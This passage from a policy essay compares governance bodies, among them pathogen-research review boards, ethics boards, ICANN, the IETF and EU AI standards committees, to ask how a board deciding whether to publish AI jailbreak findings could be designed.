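Scientists disagree about how the policy will work. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of risky pathogen research, said it could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology fears the broad categories will stop work needed against future outbreaks. Both worries are more about how the policy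 defines risky research than about who reviews it. Even a well-chosen board will probably make inconsistent decisions if the rule is vague.

Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to create the new body, and the earlier suspension of funding stays in force until they finish their guidance and the reviews can begin. Bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would go further by creating an independent board with binding power to approve or reject federal funding for high-risk biology. A Senate committee sent one of these bills, the *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), to the full Senate that September.

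The old biosecurity board still exists on paper, but in September 2026 NIH listed only five voting members for its 25 seats and no meeting since November 2024. With five members, three people make a quorum. The charter on NIH's page was filed on 7 April 2024 and was due to expire two years later unless the government renewed it. The page showed no newer charter, although federal law requires the board to exist. The July 2026 policy does not mention the board.

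Its latest assignment, tied to the 2024 rules, was to advise on AI models and datasets that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The assignment included when to release such models and when to host them for approved users only. The page lists no report on the subject.

### How consistent are research ethics boards?

The biosecurity board judged only a handful of papers, and no similar board judged the same ones. Research ethics boards, which protect people who take part in studies, offer a better test of consistency. The United States has thousands of them, and large studies used to need approval from one at every site.

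They also have lay members. American regulations require each board to have at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person with no connection to the institution, though the same person may fill both roles. A full meeting cannot approve a study unless a non-scientist is present. University officials may stop a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has rejected.

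*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes how 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs handled the same low-risk study. The researchers had designed it to qualify for a quick review, and ten sites gave it one. Thirty-one insisted on a full review, one decided that it needed no review, and one rejected it as too risky. Two sites picked at random would have a 44% chance of having handled the study differently.

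Approval times varied just as much, from 52 to 798 days with a median of 286, and the researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process. Three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12% asked for any change to the substance or procedures of the study. Most of the rest wanted different wording in the consent form.

These boards differed more on procedure than on the final decision, since only one of the 43 turned the study down. That is somewhat reassuring, but the study was an easy case. More worryingly, 12 sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. A board trying to make a harmless project safer can make it slightly worse, and a release board might similarly delay a warning that developers need.

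Ethics boards disagree more when they have to judge the risk itself. In *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards for Pediatric Research?*, Shah, Whittle and colleagues (2004) asked 188 chairs of ethics boards to classify common procedures on healthy children. For an allergy skin test, 23% called the risk minimal, 43% a minor increase over minimal, and 27% more than a minor increase. Those labels determine whether a study may go ahead. Doctors have given this test for generations and know its side effects well. Nobody has comparable experience with releasing jailbreaks or deliberately flawed models, so members of an AI board would probably disagree at least as much unless they had worked examples to follow.

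Since 2020, the American government has required most federally funded studies at several American sites to use a single ethics board. This removes the duplicated work and contradictory instructions. It doesn't make any board more likely to be right, and there is no second board to catch a mistake. But researchers can no longer benefit from finding the most permissive site, which is the form the unilateralist's curse would take here.

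### What do lay members contribute?

Lay members often do less of a board's work than the rules might suggest. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) observed boards at leading medical centres for *The Participation of Community Members on Medical Institutional Review Boards* and found that community members played a smaller role than other members in reviewing studies. Sengupta and Lo (2003) interviewed 32 non-scientist or unaffiliated members for *The Roles and Experiences of Nonaffiliated and Non-scientist Members of Institutional Review Boards*. Most enjoyed serving, but some had felt intimidated or disrespected by the scientists.

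Lay members' best-documented contribution is to consent forms, where they can tell researchers what an ordinary patient will not understand. They bring real expertise here, because a scientist who has written a form is a poor judge of whether it is clear. A release board might usefully ask its lay members a similar question, such as whether a public warning would tell users what to do, though they may not be able to say how many models a jailbreak works on.

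It is less clear whom community members represent. For *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, Klitzman (2012) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members, and found uncertainty about whether community members were supposed to speak for the local community, for research participants or only for themselves. For example, a retired teacher who lives near a hospital but doesn't work there has no obvious claim to speak for patients with a rare disease. Many boards also had trouble recruiting community members.

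None of these studies compared the decisions of boards with and without lay members, so they can't show whether lay members make ethics boards more accurate. Such a comparison would be difficult in the United States because the regulations require every board to have lay members. Under the new pathogen policy, each institution that proposes potentially dangerous work must have a local review committee of at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, but ASPR only encourages institutions to add people from the local community.

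Ethics boards are also a limited model for release boards because, under American regulations, they are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's results among its risks. An ethics board could therefore protect every volunteer in a study and approve it without asking whether criminals would use the findings, though that kind of risk is the main thing a release board has to judge.

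### Stanford's review of risks to society

In 2020 researchers at Stanford University started a review to fill this gap. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe its first year in *Ethics and Society Review*. The researchers worked with a university programme that funds AI research. Applicants had to write a statement of the risks their project posed to society and what they would do about them. A panel of professors from several disciplines read the statements and discussed changes with the applicants, who could not receive their grants until they had completed the process.

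The panel considered 41 proposals that year. The problems it raised most often were harm to minority groups, failure to involve a wide enough range of affected people, dual use, and unrepresentative data. In a survey by Bernstein and colleagues, all the researchers who responded were willing to go through the review again (95% confidence interval 87% to 100%), and 58% thought it had influenced the design of their project (37% to 77%). These intervals imply about 26 responses, so 58% is about 15 people.

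Though the survey was small, this is encouraging evidence that the researchers under review saw the process as legitimate. Researchers often resent ethics paperwork, but these ones may not have because the panel offered advice instead of simply passing or failing them. Their answers can't show that the review prevented any harm, since there was no comparison group of unreviewed projects and some applicants might have made the same changes anyway. They may also have been polite about a process that was run by their colleagues and tied to their funding.

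The panel included experts from more than one discipline but no lay members or delegates from outside the university. Its leverage came from funding, as it does under the pathogen policy. It acted before there was anything to publish, so it had time that the biosecurity board never had. The same approach would suit a team applying for a grant to build deliberately flawed models, because the team already knows what it will have to release. It would be much less useful to a team that unexpectedly finds a jailbreak halfway through a project on something else.

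### Releasing sensitive data in tiers

A small version of the controlled-access system that the biosecurity board wanted in 2012 has since appeared, without the US government running it. In October 2025 Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, led by researchers at Microsoft, published *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* in *Science*. The paper reported a weakness in the screening software that companies making DNA to order use to catch requests for dangerous sequences. Before publication, the group worked privately with the software's makers and users to fix the weakness.

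The journal article described the problem and the repair but left out sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, keeps this material and decides who may have it. It sorts the files into tiers by how much harm they could do. Applicants must give their name, institution and intended use, and biosecurity experts review each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement, which can include confidentiality terms, and receive only the material they need for their work.

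*Science* accepted the arrangement as a condition of publishing a paper that readers could not fully reproduce from the published text. In 2012 the journal had to choose between printing Fouchier's methods and withholding them with no reliable way to share them. A tiered system gives a board a third option, so a vote is less likely to depend on whether one mistake is nine times as bad as the other. The system resembles the disclosure levels that Nguyen and colleagues propose for tests of AI models.

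Somebody at IBBIS still has to decide whether a postgraduate student at an unfamiliar university has a legitimate reason to see the data, and wrongly refusing the student may go as unnoticed as any other board wrongly withholding research. The reviewers are experts, and neither the public nor DNA companies have seats. IBBIS is not a complete outsider either, because one of the paper's authors worked there and Microsoft gave it an endowment to pay for the service. This matters less than NIH's several roles did in 2012, since Microsoft has no obvious interest in which biologists see the files. But it would matter a good deal if an AI company paid the body that decided who could study its own model's failures.

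IBBIS can also move material to a less restricted tier once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation can take over the files if IBBIS closes.

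## What does internet governance by many sectors show?

Research ethics boards and the biosecurity board consist mainly of experts. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) instead shares its decisions among groups with opposing interests, including companies that sell internet addresses, trademark owners, engineers, civil-liberties campaigners and governments. Since 1998, this Los Angeles non-profit has coordinated the domain name system, which lets a computer find a website from a name such as example.org.

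ICANN also has the leverage to hold companies to decisions they dislike. A registry, the organisation that keeps the master list of names with a particular ending such as .org, runs that list under a contract with ICANN. An ending that ICANN leaves out of the central directory won't work for most people.

### How ICANN divides power

*Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (Jongen and Scholte, 2021) describes the groups that ICANN calls its community. Registries, registrars (which sell domain names to the public), internet service providers, trademark owners and other businesses each have their own body. Non-commercial users and academics share one. Technical experts advise on network addresses, security and the servers that hold the central directory. Individual users take part through "At-Large" groups, and governments through an advisory committee. The community develops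 policy, the board decides whether to adopt it, and the staff carry it out.

According to ICANN, its board has 16 voting directors, and a Nominating Committee chooses eight of them. Three other bodies choose two each, one responsible for network addresses, one for national domain endings such as .uk, and one for general endings such as .com. The At-Large groups choose one, and the chief executive has the last seat. Registries, registrars, other businesses and non-commercial users all belong to the body for general endings, so they share its two seats. Governments have only a non-voting liaison.

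The community's bodies therefore fill seven seats directly, too few to win a vote alone, while the Nominating Committee's eight appointees and the chief executive together have enough votes to win. All directors must act in ICANN's interest and not as delegates of whoever chose them, so the sectors are supposed to bargain before a question reaches the board.

ICANN also used to have directors elected by internet users. Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who had campaigned for elections, told Hendrix (2025), in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, that the winners included some of ICANN's critics, one of them from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. The rest of the board kept them out of its decisions, and ICANN later replaced the elections with working groups, review committees and comment periods, which Mueller regards as a substitute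 for real accountability. He was on the losing side of that argument, but the episode does show that board seats give outsiders little power if insiders can abolish those seats.

### The 2016 transfer

Until 2016 ICANN worked under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, and other governments resented the special power this gave the United States. In 2014 the department announced that it would give up its role. Georgia Tech attributes the decision to international pressure, which had grown after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance.

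Few people trusted ICANN to govern itself, so the department made reform a condition of the transfer. The community negotiated new bylaws, which the board adopted on 27 May 2016. Crocker (2016), in *ICANN Board adopts the new Bylaws*, credited hundreds of hours of work by the community and its lawyers. ICANN (2016) set out how the community could collectively reject certain board decisions, remove directors or recall the entire board. The contract ended that October, and the domain name system kept working.

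The talks on ending United States control are the best evidence from ICANN that many sectors can settle something important by negotiation. Companies, engineers, campaigners and governments agreed on what amounts to a constitution in about two years, and the arrangement has lasted. But the conditions were unusually favourable. If the talks had failed, the United States would have kept control, which most participants wanted to end. The Commerce Department could also reject a bad agreement. On a release board, members who are happy with the default outcome would have much less reason to compromise.

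### The sale of .org

Many non-profits have .org addresses, and a non-profit called the Public Interest Registry has run the .org domain since 2003. The domain's users already had a grievance against ICANN over prices. Until 2019, the registry could raise the price of a .org address by no more than 10% a year. When ICANN proposed removing that limit, it received more than 3,300 comments, according to The Register (2019), though ICANN consultations rarely attract more than 50. Over 98% of the comments opposed the change, and six supported it.

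ICANN removed the limit anyway. The board never held a formal vote. Staff consulted the directors twice, the directors did not object, and the chief executive was responsible for the decision (Murphy, *ICANN explains how .org pricing decision was made*, 2019). The board then rejected requests to reconsider. Customers nearly always oppose higher prices, so the number of complaints doesn't show that the decision was wrong. But three and a half years after the change, an independent panel found that ICANN had made the decision improperly (CircleID, *Removal of Price Caps for .ORG and .INFO Found Improper by IRP*, 2023).

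In November 2019 the registry announced that its parent, the Internet Society, had agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.13 billion. The registry would become a for-profit company with $360 million of debt. The sale needed ICANN's consent, and ICANN's contract with the registry did not allow it to withhold that consent unreasonably.

Becerra (2020), then California's attorney general, listed some of the objectors in his letter *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement*. They included 824 non-profits, members of Congress, state charity officials, UN human-rights experts and ICANN's own At-Large Advisory Committee. ICANN's founding chair and its first chief executive also urged Becerra to act.

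The board did not decide on the sale right away. ICANN asked the registry for more information three times, and the two agreed to extend the deadline five times. The directors held a public forum in March 2020, received about 30 briefings and spent at least a thousand hours preparing, according to ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020). Meanwhile, ICANN's staff were pushing for approval, according to The Register's *ICANN delays .org sell off after California's attorney general intervenes* (2020).

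ICANN is a California non-profit, so the state's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, supervises it. He had sent it a subpoena in January. On 15 April, the day before the board was due to decide on the sale, he wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval" and promised "whatever action necessary" to protect non-profits. The board put off its decision. The Register's sources said that the directors had debated the sale at the meeting, but the entry in ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) reads only "Item removed from agenda."

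The board refused consent on 30 April, five and a half months after the registry asked for it. It objected to the debt, Ethos's inexperience and how little it knew about some of the investors. Ethos had offered to create a council that could veto changes to the registry's policies on censorship and personal data. The directors replied that the registry's own board would have to approve the council's members, so the registry's owners might come to control the council. The same objection would apply to an AI company that approved the members of its own release board.

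Domain Incite's *ICANN's .org decision was NOT unanimous, and it was made in secret* reports that two directors voted against the refusal and one abstained. All three had been selected by the Nominating Committee. One of the dissenters, Avri Doria, explained in ICANN's *Director Voting Statement for Resolutions 2020.04.30.01* (2020) that she thought the buyers' commitments would serve the public better than leaving the registry with a parent that guaranteed nothing on data or free expression. The board had apparently made the decision at an earlier session for which it published no minutes.

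It is unclear whether the board would have approved the sale without Becerra's letter. It had never voted for approval, and it wrote that the letter supported the refusal but did not determine it. But the timing suggests that the letter mattered a great deal. Critics thought this set a bad precedent. CircleID's *ICANN, Attorney Generals, Ends, Means and Unintended Ends* (2020) warns that Becerra could become the "Supreme Court" of ICANN, to whom any company might appeal a pending decision it disliked. CircleID's *Preserving ICANN's Independence Through Bold Action, Not Inaction* (2020) replies that ICANN protects its independence by taking its public-interest duty seriously, so that regulators have no cause to step in.

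The refusal was probably right, given the debt and the unanswered questions about the investors. But it is less impressive as an example of governance by many sectors, because the official who seems to have changed the outcome had no place in ICANN's structure, and the community did not visibly use the powers it had won in 2016.

### Seven years from temporary rule to permanent policy

Anyone could once look up the name, address and telephone number of most domain owners in a public directory called WHOIS. Police and trademark lawyers used it to trace fraudsters, and spammers used it to find addresses. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, made publishing these details legally risky.

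The board responded quickly with a temporary rule. According to ICANN (2024), it kept as much of the old directory as possible while bringing ICANN's contracts into line with the law. Registrars kept collecting the information but hid most personal details, which people with a legitimate reason could ask to see.

The permanent policy took effect on 21 August 2025, according to Dreyfus' *ICANN's Registration Data Policy* (2025). That was seven years and three months after the temporary rule. Disagreement between sectors explains only part of the delay. A community working group finished its main recommendations early in 2019, but ICANN did not publish the resulting policy until February 2024, and companies then had 18 months to prepare. One recommendation, a timeline for answering urgent requests for hidden data, was still outstanding. ICANN added it on 12 May 2026, according to its *Registration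 Data Policy* (2026), almost eight years after the temporary rule.

Hiding data from the public and disclosing it on request is a form of controlled access, so a release board could face similar delays. It could copy the ICANN board's first step by restricting a dangerous paper at once and debating the details later. But ICANN's rules limit such emergency measures to one year, and when the year ended, an interim policy kept the same restrictions in place. A time limit on withholding a paper would achieve little if the release board could extend the restriction through a new policy.

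### Who takes part, and who trusts ICANN?

In 2018 and 2019, Jongen and Scholte interviewed 467 ICANN insiders (directors, staff and community members) and 62 people active elsewhere in internet governance. They asked each person to rate their confidence in several bodies from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high). The averages were as follows.

| Body | ICANN insiders | Others in internet governance |
|---|---|---|
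| Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards | 3.14 | 2.80 |
| Regional registries for network addresses | 2.99 | 2.28 |
| ICANN | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| Internet Governance Forum | 2.02 | 2.52 |
| Respondent's national government | 1.96 | 1.58 |
| International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency | 1.50 | 1.71 |

Average confidence in ICANN was higher among its staff (3.11) and directors (3.00) than among community members (2.45). It differed little between sectors, ranging from 2.39 for civil society to 2.79 for academics. That is an achievement, because these groups often want opposite things from ICANN. A release board would achieve something similar if AI developers and consumer groups trusted it about equally.

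The scores are probably too favorable to ICANN, however. Only 41% of the community members whom Jongen and Scholte approached gave an interview, and people who had given up on ICANN were not in the sample. The interviews also ended before the .org sale. In a separate survey of 860 political and social leaders, about half had no opinion of ICANN or didn't answer. The researchers did not survey the general public because so few people have heard of ICANN.

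Participation is also very unequal. Jongen and Scholte (2022), in *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, found that 120 of the 467 insiders were white men over 40 who came from richer countries and had advanced English. Only five were women of colour aged 40 or under who came from poorer countries and lacked advanced English. The insiders rated inequality of influence from 0 (none) to 3 (the greatest), with average scores of 2.21 for language, 2.18 for world region and 1.13 for gender. Several said that people with weaker English hesitate to join discussions or take the microphone. These are impressions, and a count of who speaks at meetings would be firmer evidence, but nearly half of the insiders gave language the maximum score.

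Yet people who saw these inequalities had about as much confidence in ICANN as people who did not, even when they belonged to the disadvantaged group. The one exception was inequality between regions. Jongen and Scholte conclude that insiders are unlikely to insist on greater equality, because they care more about things such as whether ICANN is accountable and solves problems. Members of a release board might likewise say they trusted it even if the person who knew most about a jailbreak, the board's only Swahili speaker, had said little.

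### A forum that does not decide

The Internet Governance Forum is an annual UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and civil society discuss many of the same questions. It cannot make rules. In December 2025, after a review of two decades of UN internet policy, the General Assembly made the forum permanent, so its mandate no longer needs to be renewed periodically.

The forum makes no decisions, so it can't deadlock, and companies have less reason to try to control it. But it also could not have stopped the sale of .org. ICANN insiders had less confidence in the forum than in ICANN. The other respondents had more confidence in the forum, but Jongen and Scholte had recruited them from its regular participants. Each group preferred the body it knew best, so the scores can't show whether people trust a body more when it makes no decisions.

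AI researchers could use such a forum to discuss general norms, such as which kinds of findings should be under controlled access. The forum would be little help to a team that needs an answer about a particular jailbreak this week.

### Two readings of the record

ICANN became independent of any national government after a struggle of 15 to 20 years, an achievement Mueller thinks people underestimate. Many now scoff at the idea that the internet could govern itself. Mueller sees a similar problem in AI, which no single country can easily control and which rival countries are unlikely to govern together.

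In Jongen and Scholte's summary, critics of this kind of governance complain of amateurism, inefficiency, poor compliance and capture by special interests. Others accept that ICANN works but doubt that it is a model for AI. CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* points out that ICANN has a narrow technical job and has wisely avoided governing what people put on the internet. A release board, by contrast, would have to judge the content of the research.

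ICANN has kept the domain name system working and rival sectors talking to each other for more than 25 years. But in each of the three cases, much of the pressure to act came from outside ICANN. The Commerce Department insisted on reform before the 2016 transfer, Becerra threatened action over .org, and European law required the board to hide owners' data. ICANN faced no comparable pressure when it removed the price limit, and it disregarded nearly everyone who commented. Its history is therefore better evidence for a mixed board with a strong outside check than for a mixed board alone.

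### How a release decision differs

ICANN can change most of its decisions later. It could restore a price limit in a new contract, and it has already amended the policy on owners' data. Approving the .org sale would have been an exception. A participant on an ICANN mailing list argued that reviews and appeals would have come too late, because ICANN could not have undone the sale after approving it. ICANN's refusal left the registry free to apply again.

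Publishing a jailbreak is as irreversible as approving that sale, which is a reason to withhold the jailbreak when the evidence is unclear. But this reason is weaker than it was for .org, because the registry kept running normally while ICANN deliberated, whereas delaying a decision about a jailbreak also delays repairs.

Secrecy matters even more. ICANN's directors saw confidential documents about the sale, but the public knew who was buying the registry and roughly on what terms, so hundreds of non-profits could object and an attorney general could intervene. A release board could not ask 3,300 people whether to publish a jailbreak without telling them much of what it was trying to protect. The outside check would have to come from a few people with access to the file and the power to challenge the board.

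## Why do standards committees and split boards stall?

ICANN took more than seven years to replace a temporary rule with a permanent one, and it is hard to tell how much of that time was due to disagreement. Technical standards committees offer better evidence. Like ICANN, they need rival companies, academics and campaigners to agree, and one of them, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), keeps public records of when each proposal arrived, how often its authors revised it and what became of it.

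### How rough consensus works

The IETF writes the standards that let computers exchange data over the internet. Anyone may join its working groups, which do most of their work by email. A proposal starts as an Internet Draft, and its authors revise it in response to criticism. When the group's chair thinks members broadly agree, the chair announces a last call for comments. The draft then goes to a steering group of about 20 people, who ask the whole IETF for comments before approving it.

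The chair is looking for "rough consensus", which *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) distinguishes from unanimity and majority voting. Requiring unanimity would let one stubborn person stop everything, while a majority vote would let the group ignore a serious flaw that only a few members had noticed. IETF chairs are therefore supposed to look for unanswered objections instead of counting supporters. A chair may go ahead despite a continuing objection if the group has understood it, considered it and given a good reason for not acting on it.

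In one of Resnick's examples, 100 people support a protocol and a few warn that it will clog the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In another, a handful of experts have answered a colleague's objection, and the colleague recruits 100 people to repeat it. If the newcomers have nothing to add, the chair can still declare rough consensus. By this standard, it would have mattered little that there were 3,300 comments on .org prices, but ICANN would have had to answer the objection that most of them shared.

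At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal, partly because a hum doesn't look like a vote. The hum is meant to show where discussion should start. Resnick admits that many chairs use it to end discussion, and that participants sometimes give up from exhaustion or trade one bad idea for another.

Rough consensus works better for disagreements about facts than about values, because nobody can show that a reply to an objection about values is correct. It also gives the chair a lot of power, since the chair decides which objections the group has answered. IETF participants can appeal the chair's decisions, but that takes more time.

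### What commercial stakes did to the IETF

In 1993 about half of the IETF's participants came from the private sector, and by 2001 more than 80% did. By then, many companies had products or patents whose value depended on which draft became the standard. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) investigated whether these commercial interests slowed the IETF down.

Simcoe's 2010 manuscript covers 2,601 drafts that 249 working groups considered between 1993 and 2003. Of these drafts, 1,053 became proposed standards, after an average of 774 days. Simcoe measured commercial conflict by his "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of email domains on a group's mailing list in the previous year that belonged to .com or .net organisations.

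A group full of companies might be slow because it has a harder technical problem. To account for this, Simcoe compared standards with 553 documents that the IETF published without endorsing, such as advice and descriptions of experiments. These documents came from similar groups and went through the same review, but companies had little reason to fight over them. If commercial groups were slow only because their problems were harder, they should have been slow to produce both kinds of document.

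For each extra percentage point of commercial participation, the gap between standards and unendorsed documents widened by 7.8 days (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 12). Commercial participation rose by 30 points over the period, so Simcoe concluded that it had added about eight months to a typical standard. But the gap widened partly because unendorsed documents from more commercial groups came out sooner. For standards alone, the estimate was 4.2 days a point, or about four months over the period. A method that allowed for authors moving controversial drafts off the standards track gave 12.3 days a point.

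The effect was largest for the standards closest to the applications people use, where companies were developing new products. It was much smaller for the older, more settled standards beneath them. This pattern supports Simcoe's explanation, because companies had more to lose in the newer areas.

Standards with an author from a university or non-profit took about five months longer still, relative to unendorsed documents. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to trade. A company can offer a cheap licence for its patents or give way in another working group, but a professor who cares about only one standard can't do either. A consumer delegate on a release board might also have little to trade. But when Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, the estimate fell to three months, which could be due to chance.

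Commercial conflict explains only part of the slowdown. Publication times rose by 49 days a year for standards, but also by 31 days a year for documents that nobody had much reason to block. Simcoe inferred conflict from email addresses rather than observing it directly, and those addresses would also change as a technology became more important. Still, even the lower estimate of four months is longer than a board could usually take to decide whether to release a jailbreak.

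### What delay can buy

Some of this delay may be worthwhile. In Simcoe's mathematical model, members improve their proposals while they bargain. They bargain for too long only if each gains privately from winning and the winner can't easily compensate the losers. Members of a release board can offer each other redactions or a short delay, but they can't pay a delegate to change her vote.

Farrell and Simcoe considered a harsher case, in which members can neither compromise nor pay each other, in *Choosing the rules for consensus standardization* (2012). Two sponsors each have a proposal, and each knows only how good their own is. They hold out until one concedes. If a proposal of quality *q* wins, its sponsor gets *Wq* and the rival gets *Lq*, where *W* is larger than *L*. The strength of their vested interest is

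*v* = (*W* − *L*) / *L*.

Conceding is worth the same to a sponsor however good their own proposal is, but winning is worth more if it is good. Sponsors of better proposals therefore hold out longer, and the better proposal wins. The price is the time this takes. In the 2009 version of the paper, Farrell and Simcoe show that if the losing proposal has quality *q*, the share of the value that survives the delay is

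[*K*(*q*) / μ]^*v*.

Here μ is the average quality of all proposals, and *K*(*q*) is the part of that average contributed by proposals better than *q*. If qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the winner gets twice as much as the loser, this share is 1 − *q*². The committee then loses 9% of the value when the losing proposal has quality 0.3, and 81% when it has quality 0.9. Delays are longest when both proposals are good and it hardly matters which one wins.

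With these numbers, holding out to the end gives an average result of 0.53 after allowing for the delay, only slightly more than the 0.50 from tossing a coin at the start. If the winner gets three times as much as the loser, holding out gives 0.46, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Farrell and Simcoe found that a neutral member with a tie-breaking vote can improve on both methods, even without knowing which proposal is better. This member lets the sponsors hold out for a while, so that the weakest proposals drop out, and then picks one of the remaining proposals at random. In the example with the smaller vested interest, the best time to step in is when delay has reduced the value by a ninth, and the average result rises to 0.57. A lay member of a release board could do this without understanding the engineering.

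The model assumes that each sponsor would rather accept the other's proposal than have none. That fits two delegates who disagree about how to warn people of a jailbreak, but not a member who wants the board to publish nothing, because she loses nothing by waiting and never has to concede. Her colleagues therefore can't infer from her persistence how good her argument is.

### A vote that cost a member

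The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages and browsers, spent about four years on Encrypted Media Extensions, an interface that lets browsers play copy-protected films. Netflix and the film industry wanted it. The Free Software Foundation opposed all copy protection, while other members worried about laws against bypassing it. The W3C ended the dispute with a vote.

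The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, proposed a compromise. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017) describes it as a covenant in which the participants would promise not to use those laws against people such as security researchers. The two sides never agreed on it.

In 2017 the W3C's leaders approved the EME standard for DRM without consensus. The EFF then made the first member appeal in the consortium's history, according to Frobnicator's *EFF Resigns From Web Consortium In Wake of EME DRM Standardization*. Members voted 58.4% in favour and 30.8% against, with 10.8% abstaining, according to ETCentric's *W3C Officially Recommends EME Spec for DRM Protection*. The W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and the EFF resigned.

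Almost a third of the voters were opposed, so this was not consensus in the ordinary sense. But the objectors had little leverage. Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a "Recommendation or Web Standard"* commented that publication would change little commercially because the market had already adopted the streaming technology. The EFF could have denied copy protection the W3C's approval by blocking the standard, but probably couldn't have kept it out of browsers. Companies that could carry on without the W3C had little reason to accept the covenant.

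A release board could also settle disputes by voting, which would be faster than waiting for the minority to give in. But outvoted members may leave, and a board that loses its civil-liberties group this way is less representative the next time it votes.

### Europe's late AI standards

The European Union's AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies use to choose job applicants. Technical standards are supposed to turn these requirements into detailed instructions. Once the European Commission has reviewed a standard and listed it in the EU's official journal, regulators presume that a company following it has met the legal requirements that the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

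In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, and experts draft the documents in a joint committee called JTC 21. EU law defines consensus much as the IETF does. The regulation Nottingham quotes does not require unanimity, but no major interest group may still be firmly opposed on a point of substance.

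The standards were due by August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported in April that they would not be ready until 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they asked JTC 21 to give six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the work. The European Commission must still review each finished standard before companies can use it to get the presumption of conformity, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

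Disagreement was only one cause of JTC 21's delay. Adam Leon Smith, in *What happened*, calls the committee "one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory" and says that consensus-building contributed to the delay. But Smith also blames the complexity of the subject, a tight timetable, a shortage of resources and legal requirements that no existing standard covered. The Commission didn't need the committee's consensus to write its guidance on high-risk systems, but it still missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 and then postponed the guidance again, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches*.

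Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Because of the delay, the Commission proposed in November 2025 that they apply only once standards and other support were available, or by December 2027 at the latest for most of the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. This is fair to companies that can't tell what the law requires, but it would also mean that companies that disliked the duties benefited from further committee delays until the final date. There is no good evidence that anyone on JTC 21 stalled on purpose, but a release board shouldn't give its members an incentive to stall.

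### Why a board may keep a policy that nobody likes

Boards can stall because members want different things, but *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and colleagues, 2020) shows that a board can also reject a change that every member thinks is an improvement. A member may vote against such a change because it would become the starting point for the board's next decision.

Suppose a release board has two members, a developers' delegate and a consumer delegate, who must both agree to any change. The board has no policy on jailbreaks that affect several companies, so reports pile up unanswered. Both delegates rate this situation at 0 points a quarter. The board considers one proposal each quarter. This quarter's is to warn developers privately, which is worth 10 points a quarter to the developers' delegate and 4 to the consumer delegate. Next quarter's may be to warn the public, which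 is worth 4 to the developers' delegate and 10 to the consumer delegate.

Both prefer private warnings to no policy. But if she agrees to them now, he will veto public warnings next quarter, because he would drop from 10 points to 4. Over the two quarters she would get 8 points. If she blocks private warnings, the board will still have no policy next quarter, and he will then accept public warnings, because 4 is better than 0. If the chance that public warnings come up is *p*, and private warnings come up again otherwise, waiting gives her an average of

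10*p* + 4(1 − *p*).

This is more than 8 if *p* is above two-thirds, and she then votes to keep a situation that she and her colleague both think is the worst available. In an earlier version of the paper, Donaldson and colleagues wrote that the fear of deadlock causes deadlock.

Diversity makes stalling more likely when members want different outcomes. If each delegate valued their favourite policy at 8 and the other's at 6, the consumer delegate would accept private warnings now, because she would get 12 points by accepting and at most 8 by waiting. Differences in knowledge don't have this effect, because an engineer and a police officer who want the same outcome have no reason to block each other.

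Members also have more reason to block a decision if they expect to live with it for longer. If next quarter's policy would stay in force for two years, the consumer delegate would block private warnings even if the chance of getting public ones were only 10%. *Deadlock on the Board*, an ECGI paper by Donaldson and colleagues, therefore advises companies to beware of too much diversity and to encourage shorter terms for directors. It also points out that a chief executive may want a divided board, because directors who can't agree on a replacement will leave the chief executive in place. An AI company that wanted weak oversight could similarly appoint critics who would never agree with one another.

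This is a theory, and the causes of real deadlocks are rarely clear. Columbia Business School's *The Key to Solving Deadlocked Boards* gives Uber as an example. In the summer of 2017, the company went months without a chief executive, though apparently everyone thought any of the alternatives would be better than none. Meg Whitman, a leading candidate, withdrew because the board was "still too fractured". That fits the model, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that each faction expected the others to give in.

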